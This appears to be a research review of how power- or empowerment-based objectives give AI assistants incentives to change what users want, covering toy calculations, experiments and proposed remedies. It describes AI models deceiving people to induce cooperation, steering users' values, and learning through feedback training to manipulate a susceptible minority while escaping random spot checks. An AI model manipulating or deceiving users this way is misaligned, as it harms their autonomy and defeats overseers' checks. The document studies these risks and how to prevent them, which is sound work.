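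The lie doesn't change the two people's final goals, but it makes someone who would have defected want to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better total might justify the deception, and they write in their 2026 conclusion that it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable. This is hard to accept without knowing whether the two people would agree to the deception, and the example leaves out what happens after they discover that the assistant lied. As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing the assistant for any gap between what people expect of each other and what the assistant predicts. That would discourage this kind of lie, but not persuasion that leaves those expectations accurate.

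### Weighting goals by what the person seems to want

An assistant that treats every possible goal alike will spend effort on things nobody around it wants. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could start ignorant and gradually learn which goals a person has. The formula would then use an average weighted by the latest estimate instead of the plain sum. They note that the designers could set how fast the assistant learns and forgets, and so choose any point between pure empowerment and an ordinary assistant that pursues the person's estimated goals.

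They do not say what this does to the incentive to change her goals, but the four doors make it clear. The weighted average starts at 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.418. If she wants only B, and the assistant has learned this, it is 0.81. In bits:

| What the assistant does | All four goals count equally, permanently | Goals count by what she is found to want |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | −1.26 |
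| Repairs door A | 1.70 | −0.30 |
| Makes her want only B | 1.42 | −0.30 |
| Makes her want all four equally | 1.42 | −0.58 |
| Makes her want only A | 1.42 | −2.00 |

The figures in the last column are lower partly because they use an average instead of a sum. Making her want only B now gains 0.95 bits, the same as repairing the door. The pattern is the same as when an assistant scores attainable utility by what she later wants. The exponent increases the assistant's incentive to give her easier goals. For a person who gets each step right 90% of the time, replacing a three-step goal with a one-step goal raises her chance of success by 23% and the square of that chance by 52%.

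Mixing the learned estimate of her wants with equal weights doesn't avoid the problem. If the estimate supplies only a tenth of the weight, making her want only B gains 0.09 bits and repairing the door gains 0.33. At half the weight, the gains are 0.44 and 0.57. So even a slight dependence on her actual wants makes persuasion worth about a quarter as much as the repair, which is enough reason to persuade her if doing so takes little effort. Slower learning delays the reward, but that matters little to an assistant that plans far ahead.

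The weights could instead stay fixed after an initial period of learning. In the 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham briefly consider fixed weights that treat some goals as more plausible than others, though these aren't based on any individual. With weights fixed at 70/10/10/10, making her want only B would leave the score at −1.26. The assistant would also have no reason to lock in her old wants, since the formula scores how well she would do if she still had them. But its help would gradually become outdated. If she lost interest in door A for her own reasons, the assistant would still give most of the weight to repairing it.

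Heitzig and Potham mention another way to make the assistant more useful, which is to let it pursue a person's estimated goals but forbid actions that would reduce people's power in the long run. If this limit measures power by the equal-weight count, it would stop the assistant from locking doors or taking away her money. It would not stop the assistant from making her want only B, because her power would stay at 1.42 bits, and pursuing her estimated goals could give the assistant a reason to change her wants.

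## What trained systems do when changing users' preferences pays

These incentives come from formulas, and they do harm only if training leads a system to act on them. No published experiment appears to have tested this with an assistant that was rewarded for a person's power and could also alter that person's goals. Researchers have trained assistants with this kind of reward to change a simulated person's surroundings, but the evidence about changing what people want comes from systems trained for engagement, approval or general helpfulness.

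### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Claire Yang and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test of the damage a power objective can do. They built Disempower-Grid, a collection of simulated 5-by-5 grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal by the shortest path. When either arrives, she earns a point and her next goal appears at a random open position.

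One version of the assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment three steps ahead, without seeing anyone's goals. Another learned to get the user to her goal. The bystander's empowerment did not count in either version's reward. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They then counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random:

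| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for reaching the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-seeking assistant froze the bystander because her movements interfered with its plans for the user. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so freezing her gained little. A weaker assistant did harm in another way, by pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal, where it could not pull them back, and then standing on the goal for the rest of the episode.

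The rates depend heavily on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that spot. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed her. It would not count if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing.

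Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which each person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned fewer points.

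The experiment is good evidence that an assistant rewarded for one person's power can damage something its reward leaves out, in this case a second person's power. Channel capacity and the count of attainable goals both leave out what the user wants, so an assistant trained on either could plausibly damage her wants as a side effect. This is an argument by analogy, because nobody's wants were at risk in Disempower-Grid.

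### Simulated people whose goals stay put

A path-planning program moved the user and the bystander, and their next goals were random, so the assistant could not change either person's goals. Other tests of power objectives have the same limitation. The trapped person in Du and colleagues' grid had a fixed goal, Myers and colleagues' cook imitated recorded players, and Ellis and colleagues trained their coding assistant on finished programs. Heitzig and Potham's robot could not talk to anyone, and they call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

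Making the user's goals changeable would not have been enough to make Disempower-Grid a test of effective empowerment, because of how Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment. Their algorithm tries each of the user's possible first moves equally often, then moves everyone at random for two more steps. The score is how much her final position reveals about her first move. The calculation does not use her actual choices, so a single score, like channel capacity, does not depend on what she wants and would not have been lower if her wants were settled.

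But the assistant adds up these readings over 50 steps, and what the user wants determines where she spends those steps. If she has four possible moves and the grid is otherwise empty, the algorithm gives about 0.62 bits when she stands in the middle and 0.27 bits when she stands in a corner. An assistant that could influence her next goal would therefore gain by making her more interested in the middle of the grid and less interested in the corners.

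This experiment would be easy to run because it needs only one extra action for the assistant, such as a remark that makes a central goal more likely to come next. The result would show whether ordinary training teaches the assistant to influence the user's goals or only to move boxes. A second version could calculate empowerment from the user's real choices and check whether the assistant makes her goals more varied.

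### Persuasion on purpose

An assistant can act on such an incentive only if it can change what people want. Chatbots can at least change closely related attitudes. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of these acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift the rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

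The first chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 of them had also rated a scenario below five, and their ratings for those scenarios rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings for the control scenarios barely changed.

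It is safer to say that the effect lasted over the two weeks than that it grew. The abstract describes it as growing, but the later ratings do not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation.

The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Someone who gives an extreme rating partly by chance will probably give a milder one next time, even without a chatbot. The control scenarios don't rule out this explanation, since their ratings started near the middle, at about 5.5, and had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis did rule it out. The evidence would be more convincing if the chatbot had also pushed some people away from the middle.

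A larger study of opinions provides firmer evidence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested text that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A survey after the task found that participants' views had moved towards the assistant's position.

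Particle.news' news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale. It also reports that views moved even when people did not accept the suggested text, and that warnings about bias made little difference. A survey right after the task can't show how long the new opinions last.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and elaborating the assistant's suggestions. Rejecting a suggested argument may therefore not protect a writer from it, because she has still spent her attention on it instead of on an argument of her own.

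In both persuasion experiments, the researchers chose which way to influence people and set the system up to push that way. The results therefore show that a system can influence people's views, but not what training would lead it to do with that ability. The experiments also concerned moral judgements and political opinions, which differ from everyday wants. A person may defend her view of the death penalty more firmly than her preference for door A over door B, in which case the preference would be easier for an assistant to change.

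### Shifts that nobody asked for

Chatbots can also change people's priorities without being told to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a comparison group. In each of three rounds, participants read a dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote a reply and answered a questionnaire about their values. In the second round, most first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot, which the researchers introduced as a thinking partner, while the comparison group read a fixed answer that combined the three systems' outputs.

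The conversations shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus, which in this research means giving more weight to values such as achievement and independence, relative to values that concern other people. The comparison group also read AI-written advice, so the shift seems to come from the conversation and not just the advice. The shift was temporary, so a single chat of this kind is unlikely to change what someone wants for long.

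*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations among people assigned personal topics and about 10% among those who could discuss anything. The paper concludes that emotional support is better only when people choose it, but that it shifts their preferences even when they don't. As with the assigned topics, a system can influence what people want just by bringing up a subject they would not have raised.

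Training may have contributed to these shifts. The researchers didn't instruct the chatbots to produce them, but the developers had already trained those chatbots, partly on human ratings. The experiments can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of any long conversation about a dilemma.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an assistant tries to steer people. In each "value manipulation" test, a simulated user states an unusual value and faces a decision where acting on it means giving something up. For example, she might care a great deal about palindromes and have to give up money for their sake. An assistant scores well if it accepts her value and helps her act on it, and loses points if it steers her towards the money.

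Across 25 models from 2024 and 2025, with 500 tests each, the average score was 42.1%. Meta's models did best, at 56.2%. Anthropic's did worst, at 25.1%, although they had the best results across the benchmark's six behaviours combined. Another language model scored the tests by deducting points for listed faults, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that the assistant manipulated three users in four.

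A low score isn't always a bad sign either. Someone about to turn down a better salary over a palindrome might be grateful if the assistant asked whether she was sure. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to provoke resistance without triggering the models' safety rules, so the results may be weak evidence of how assistants treat common ambitions. Each test also consists of one message from a simulated user, so it measures whether the assistant tries to steer the user but not whether the steering works.

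The models tended to steer users towards conventional benefits, such as money, and away from their peculiar wants. If real users went along with this, their wants would become more alike and more concerned with resources. Nobody trained these models to maximise channel capacity summed over time, but that objective rewards roughly the same change, since money keeps options open.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and his colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Value judgements were at risk when a person let the assistant decide what was right or wrong. In severe cases, she might say that she trusted only its ethical guidance.

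Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 but more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% for software development. In 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe risk to value judgements, people nearly always asked for the moral verdict themselves, with questions such as whether they were in the wrong, and they rarely argued with the answer.

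In the full sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs of an action out of line with the person's values. The researchers detected no case in which a person's value judgement had actually been distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because their method relied on the person recognizing the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets sending a message the assistant wrote can say so. But if the assistant had changed what she valued, she would judge the message by her new values and might not regret it.

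### When training pays for influence

Training can reward a system for changing users' preferences if the change raises its score. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and other colleagues, studied this in simulation. It compared recommenders optimized only for the next response with recommenders trained for engagement over a longer period. The longer-term training could lead a system to shift its simulated users' preferences.

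The researchers then judged the recommendations by two further standards, the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed if she had seen random content. Recommenders trained with a penalty based on these standards stayed significantly closer to shifts that the researchers considered safe. The method predicts a system's effect on users before deployment, and its predictions ranked the trained recommenders in the right order.

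The researchers built the simulated users so that their preferences would respond to content. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn through training to use such a response, but it does not show how strongly real people respond.

Later evidence from a working platform is ambiguous. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommendation algorithm learned from that change, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute the lasting effect to the algorithm's adaptation and not just to persuasion or novelty.

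That supports one part of the simulation, because it shows a recommender turning a passing change in behaviour into a lasting one. But the platform started the change, and the algorithm only reinforced it. The researchers also point out that a campaign can reveal preferences users already had. The algorithm may therefore have learned what people wanted without changing it, and engagement figures alone aren't enough to distinguish learning a preference from changing one.

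*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives the clearest demonstration for language models. Models trained on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled everyday use, reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly.

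A developer could easily miss this. A check of 30 random conversations has about a 55% chance of including no susceptible users. Average ratings would not reveal the problem either, because they would go up.

The experiment shows that training can teach a model to influence people when influence is rewarded. The result applies only partly to changing what people want, because the models learned to win approval. A user may give a thumbs-up because the assistant flattered her, while her goals stay the same. The researchers also decided which simulated users were susceptible and to what.

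Companies train on feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict users' "Love" reactions to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They used its predictions as a reward, counterbalanced by two other rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a Love reaction, so the people who react most often could have a large effect on training. If 2% of users reacted ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply about 17% of the reactions. Because each reaction concerns a single reply, the reward favours replies that please someone immediately and gives the chatbot little reason to spend weeks changing what that person wants.

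Users' ratings of Claude show a similar tendency to reward what pleases them at the time. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations. Those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had made a value judgement or taken an action that was not truly their own, probably because those signs often included regret.

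A standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not clearly show the same pattern as these ratings. The researchers used it to score up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowerment. Keeping the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. On these prompts, then, training Claude with this preference model would have done little to encourage or reduce disempowerment.

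The evidence that training rewards influence over users is strong in simulations but mixed for real systems. Sharma and colleagues' result comes from one company's preference model and from prompts that were not typical of ordinary use.

How far these results apply to an assistant rewarded for a person's power depends on how power is measured. Attainable utility, scored by what the person later wants, is the measure closest to approval, so the experiments on user feedback are a reasonable guide to what an assistant would learn in training. They are a poorer guide for channel capacity, because flattering people does not give them more options. Under effective empowerment, the assistant would gain from changing people only if it made them less predictable, and none of these experiments rewarded that.

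The result about the susceptible 2% is probably the one that best applies to an assistant rewarded for a person's power. If an objective rewards changing what people want, the assistant gets the most reward where the change takes the least effort. A trained assistant could therefore leave most people's wants alone and concentrate on the few who are easiest to persuade.

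## Objectives that leave out effects through the person's preferences

An assistant has no reason to seek out easily persuaded users if persuading them doesn't raise its score. Researchers have proposed two general ways to arrange this, either of which designers could add to most of the power objectives. One calculates the score as if the assistant could not influence the person's preferences. The other counts that influence but subtracts a penalty when her preferences diverge from a trajectory the designers trust.

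### Scoring as if her preferences had developed without the assistant

Farquhar and colleagues begin with parts of the world that they call delicate. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for it and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's preferences qualify on both counts, since few designers would want to list the preferences that people ought to have. Their path-specific objective therefore doesn't reward any particular preferences. It works as follows:

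1. Draw a diagram with arrows from the assistant's action to everything it affects, and from there to the score.
2. Mark the person's preferences as delicate.
3. Choose a default action, such as doing nothing, and forecast how her preferences would develop after it.
4. For each action the assistant could take, predict the effects on everything else, with the forecast preferences in place of the ones the action would produce.
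5. Take the action that scores highest in this altered prediction.

The fourth step also removes indirect influence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how behaviour and preferences affect each other, so a system that gets someone to click on something more often may also change what she likes. Under a path-specific objective, the system gets no reward for that change, whether it caused it directly or through her behaviour.

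In the four-door example, suppose the person is forecast to keep wanting door A on 70% of days. If the assistant makes her want only B, the calculation still assumes she wants A on most days and tries it. The table applies this calculation to two of the earlier objectives, with the doors sticking as they did originally.

| What the assistant does | Success by later wants | The same, path-specific | Effective empowerment | The same, path-specific |
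|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Repairs door A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.22 bits | 1.22 bits |
| Makes her want only B | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0 | 1.16 bits |
| Makes her want all four equally | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.69 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Makes her want only A | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0 | 1.16 bits |

Under a path-specific objective, the repair is the only action that still earns a reward. But the objective also removes penalties. If the assistant narrowed the person's wants to a single door, effective empowerment would previously have fallen to zero, but under this objective it stays the same. The assistant becomes indifferent to how it affects what she wants, so it has no reason to take care of it.

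A path-specific objective also leaves the assistant every other way of raising its score. When an assistant's score was channel capacity added up over two mornings, it gained 2 bits by talking the person out of an expensive dinner. Under a path-specific objective, talking her out of it gains nothing, because the score is calculated as if she still wanted the dinner and bought it. But hiding the restaurant's address still gains 2 bits. An assistant that no longer gains from persuading her may therefore obstruct her instead, though she can notice obstruction more easily.

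### What happens after an accident

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way round and 10 for taking a short path, but a man is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. The researchers marked the man's position as delicate and calculated scores as if he stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Because the scoring treated the short path as blocked even if the agent pushed him, the agent went the long way round.

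In another test, the agent acted at random 10% of the time. It occasionally pushed him in by accident and then took the short path, because its next calculation started from where he now was. Similarly, an assistant that accidentally made someone stop preferring door A would base its next forecast on her new preferences. It would have no reason to make her prefer A again, so it wouldn't lock in her old preferences, but it would stop repairing the door.

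The clumsy agent earned an average reward of 1.43, compared with 1 for the careful one. A developer who compared them by the reward they collected would therefore prefer the clumsy agent, although neither pushed anyone deliberately.

### The forecast and the diagram

Designers can make the forecast by simulating how her preferences would develop if a trustworthy policy were in charge, by applying a general rule for how such preferences usually change, or by assuming her preferences stay as they are now. Farquhar and colleagues consider the simulation the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes.

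The choice matters most when her wants are already changing. Suppose she is being put off door A because it sticks, and without help she would soon want only door B. If the forecast simulates an assistant that does nothing, the assistant gets no reward for repairing A once her wants have changed, because the simulated person never tries that door. If the forecast freezes her present wants, the assistant gets the full 0.28 a day for the repair. But she may be losing interest in A because she has outgrown it, and then freezing her wants gives the assistant a reason to repair a door she will never use. To choose well, the designers have to know why her wants are changing and whether that is a good reason.

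The forecast is also hard to check. To score a repair, the assistant combines the door as it would be after the repair with what she would want without it. Nobody can observe that combination over several steps, because the state of the door affects both her chance of getting through and what she comes to want. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem showing that experiments generally cannot identify effects of this kind beyond a single step. A simulator can calculate them, so the method depends on how accurately the simulator models the person.

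The designers must also decide what to mark as delicate. Suppose the room behind A has a second entrance that always opens, and the assistant could tell her about it. If the designers mark only her wants, this advice earns credit because she gets into the room more often. If they also mark her beliefs, the credit is calculated as if she had never heard about the entrance, so the advice earns nothing. But leaving her beliefs unmarked is also dangerous, because an assistant could falsely tell her that the room has flooded. Whether this lie changes a belief or a want depends on how the designers described her goal.

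Even with a perfect diagram, preferences can shift as a by-product. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. A path-specific objective slowed the drift in their preferences without much loss of accuracy, and all three kinds of forecast worked about equally well. The drift continued because accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly, and even random ones changed users somewhat. The researchers give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalizing. The objective would reward the system only for interesting her, but the system's recommendations would still radicalize her.

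*MONA* (2025) describes a cruder method that needs no forecast. It trains a system to optimize one step at a time and adds an approval score that takes the longer term into account. The paper uses the same theorem about arrows to prove that the system has an incentive to control its current situation and rewards, but not later ones. Like myopic reward, this method removes the incentive to persuade someone gradually, but not the incentive to make a remark that is rewarded immediately. The system also keeps an incentive to influence the current approval score, which is a weakness if the person it is talking to gives the approval.

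### Penalizing shifts away from a trusted course

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* describes the other repair, which has five steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to estimate each person's preferences from her history, and check the estimates by using them to predict her next choice.
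3. Simulate her future with the new recommender by generating a selection of items, predicting her choice, adding both to her history and repeating.
4. Simulate the course her preferences would take under behaviour that the designers trust.
5. Penalize the new recommender for the difference between the two.

The second step assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices. Without one, many explanations could fit the records. For example, someone who stops trying door A may no longer want it, or may have given up because it sticks. Under the rule used in the simulation, a person's likelihood of choosing an item rose exponentially with how well it matched her preferences.

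The difference in the last step is

D = the sum over time of [her rating of what she chose − the rating that her trusted preferences would give it].

The researchers trusted two courses, one in which her initial preferences never changed and one that they called natural. After some rearrangement, the objective at each moment becomes

score = rating by current preferences + ν₁ × rating by initial preferences + ν₂ × rating by natural preferences,

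where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. In the experiments all three ratings had equal weight, and the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% when the system trained on the true simulated users.

Suppose the three ratings have equal weights and the person with four doors would have kept her original wants. The average rating is then 0.62 if the assistant does nothing and 0.90 if it repairs door A. Making her want only B lowers the average to (0.90 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.36, making her want all four doors equally lowers it to 0.37, and making her want only A lowers it to 0.40. The penalty therefore gives the assistant a reason to avoid all three changes, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no reason to make or avoid them.

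The protection depends on how likely she was to get what she originally wanted. Suppose that on some days she would have wanted a door that opens with probability *p*, but the assistant gets her to want one that opens with probability *q*. Before the change, all three ratings are *p*. Afterwards, the rating by her current preferences is *q* and the other two are zero, because she no longer goes to the door she originally wanted. The assistant gains from the change if *q* is more than 3*p*. If door A opened on only a quarter of attempts and nobody could repair it, the assistant would gain by switching her to B on the days she would have wanted A. So the penalty gives the least protection to people's hardest ambitions, which an assistant has the most reason to talk them out of. Larger penalties raise the threshold but can't protect a want that she has no chance of satisfying.

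### Why trusting a course is a value judgement

The researchers call initial preferences a very crude standard, since people change for good reasons. To define the natural course of preferences, they imagined a user who could see all the available content, take it in, and decide freely how her preferences should develop. No such users exist, so they settled for simulated users who saw random content.

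Random content removes the recommender's choice of what to show, but somebody still chose what went into the catalogue. If most of the catalogue is gossip, a random selection will be mostly gossip too, and a penalty based on it would treat a growing taste for gossip as natural. Even under random content, the simulated users moved towards preferences that were convenient given what they expected to see, so the trusted course included something close to Elster's adaptive preferences. The researchers do not claim that their two courses include every acceptable change, and they accept that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless ones.

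An assistant has no obvious equivalent of a random recommender, because random advice would hardly be neutral. The usual choice is an assistant that does nothing, which makes the person's life without the assistant the standard. But advertising, poverty and other people's expectations shape that life too. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship arguing that unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and risk, so nobody should take those wants at face value.

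In the four-door example, suppose again that door A's sticking would lead her to want only B, while repairing it would preserve her original wants. With equal weights, the average rating after a repair is (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.09)/3 = 0.63. If the assistant does nothing and she gives up on A, the average is (0.90 + 0.09 + 0.90)/3, which is also 0.63. The assistant would therefore leave the door unrepaired if repairing it took any effort.

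### Preferences about preferences

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) criticize both repairs for ignoring what people think of their own preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about a preference. Someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and wish she liked it. People also have preferences about what they will want in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would be glad to acquire the taste, because he feels he is missing out.

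If a person wants to like mushrooms and a recommender leads him to like them, he would welcome that change in his preferences. A path-specific objective would give the recommender no credit for the change, and a penalty might discourage it. Ashton and Franklin add that a system can wrong people by denying them such a change, since they could be trapped in preferences they don't want. They argue that causal analysis cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without information about meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences.

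They also distinguish preferences about *how* one's preferences change. Most people like to develop through knowledge and experience, and few would agree to be manipulated. On their view, manipulation can be done openly. An assistant that announced its plan to put someone off door A and then wore down her resistance would still be manipulating her.

This seems like the right objection to a rule that treats all influence alike. It also means the assistant would have to learn more about the person than a system that only estimated her goals would.

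### Judging the process instead of the result

Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. By this argument, locking in people's values is the same kind of failure as manipulation. The argument's premises are that human values can change, that some changes are objectionable and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how values develop.

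Ammann, like Christman on autonomy, judges a change in what someone wants by how it came about. One person suspects that jazz has something to offer, keeps listening for weeks and comes to love it. Another acquires the same love from a cult that uses coercive persuasion and drugs. On Ammann's provisional account, the difference is that the first person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A third person, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender keeps showing them jazz videos, falls somewhere in between.

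Judging the process of change avoids having to choose between the person's earlier and later preferences as the standard. But being able to stop a change may protect people less than it seems to, because someone who is enjoying the change has little reason to stop it. Some changes that people are glad of, such as becoming a parent, also can't be stopped halfway. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, not a complete test.

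*Moral Change or Noise?* suggests looking at how people deliberated. If their moral judgements change because they have thought about the cases more carefully, an AI system should follow the later judgements. If the judgements change because people have stopped considering all the information, there is a case for keeping the earlier ones. If someone's views are still unsettled, the system should keep presenting cases before it aligns to any of those views. This approach would help with the person who loses interest in door A, since an assistant could ask what she had considered. It would help less with tastes, because people seldom deliberate about them.

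*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites another approach, from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would guide choices by a weighted combination of a person's past, present and expected future values. A system that learns only from past preferences gives future values no weight. In the paper's simulated population, anchoring people more strongly to past preferences made them worse off, though frequent updates to the system's model of them could offset some of the harm.

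But the assistant can influence what the future self wants. If the four-door score gives weight *w* to her later wants and 1 − *w* to her original ones, the score for making her want only B is 0.9*w* + 0.09(1 − *w*). This exceeds the 0.62 for doing nothing when *w* is above about 0.65. A smaller *w* removes the incentive to make this change, but it also gives the assistant less reason to help her through a change she would have been glad of.

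An assistant that takes no position on what is good for her and tries only to preserve her ability to choose still has to judge which choices matter, as the problem of listing goals showed. The alternative is paternalism, or overriding someone's wishes for her own good. A friend who hides a drunk man's car keys is probably right to do so, but the better an assistant's judgement becomes, the more interference it could defend on the same grounds.

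### Asking first and setting limits

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system which can predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask for her consent first. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it. A recommender could also tell a user what it has concluded about her, such as that she now likes 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that is right.

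However, Kanwal and Tran review evidence that asking people what they prefer helps to form the preference. People's stated preferences depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A medical treatment attracts more support when it is described by its survival rate instead of its death rate, even if the odds are the same. An assistant that gained from a yes would have a reason to word the question to make that answer more likely.

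Ashton and Franklin identify a further loophole, in which a system changes a person's meta-preferences until she consents. They leave open how easy this would be, but they expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, since a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But an assistant that talks with her every day for years has much more time to influence her than a restaurant does.

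Designers could instead allow some influence but limit the amount. Kanwal and Tran would cap both the influence of each step and the total over time, with a baseline that depends on the context. A cap on the total would address a weakness in Harms's similarity factor, which hardly penalized a large change if the assistant made it in many short steps. Suppose the designers measure influence by how many percentage points of her days the assistant moves from one door to another. Reducing the days on which she wants A from 70% to 10% then uses up 60 points of the cap, whether it takes one step or 600. It is difficult to count only the changes the assistant caused, because that again requires a forecast of what she would have wanted without it.

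A path-specific objective could also allow for consent, giving the assistant credit for effects through the person's preferences only if she had asked for the change in advance. If she had asked for help losing interest in door A because it led to a casino, helping her would count. To close Ashton and Franklin's loophole, the designers would have to mark her meta-preferences as delicate too, so that a request counted only if she would have made it without the assistant's influence. They would then need to forecast what she would have wanted to want, which is probably harder than forecasting which door she would try.
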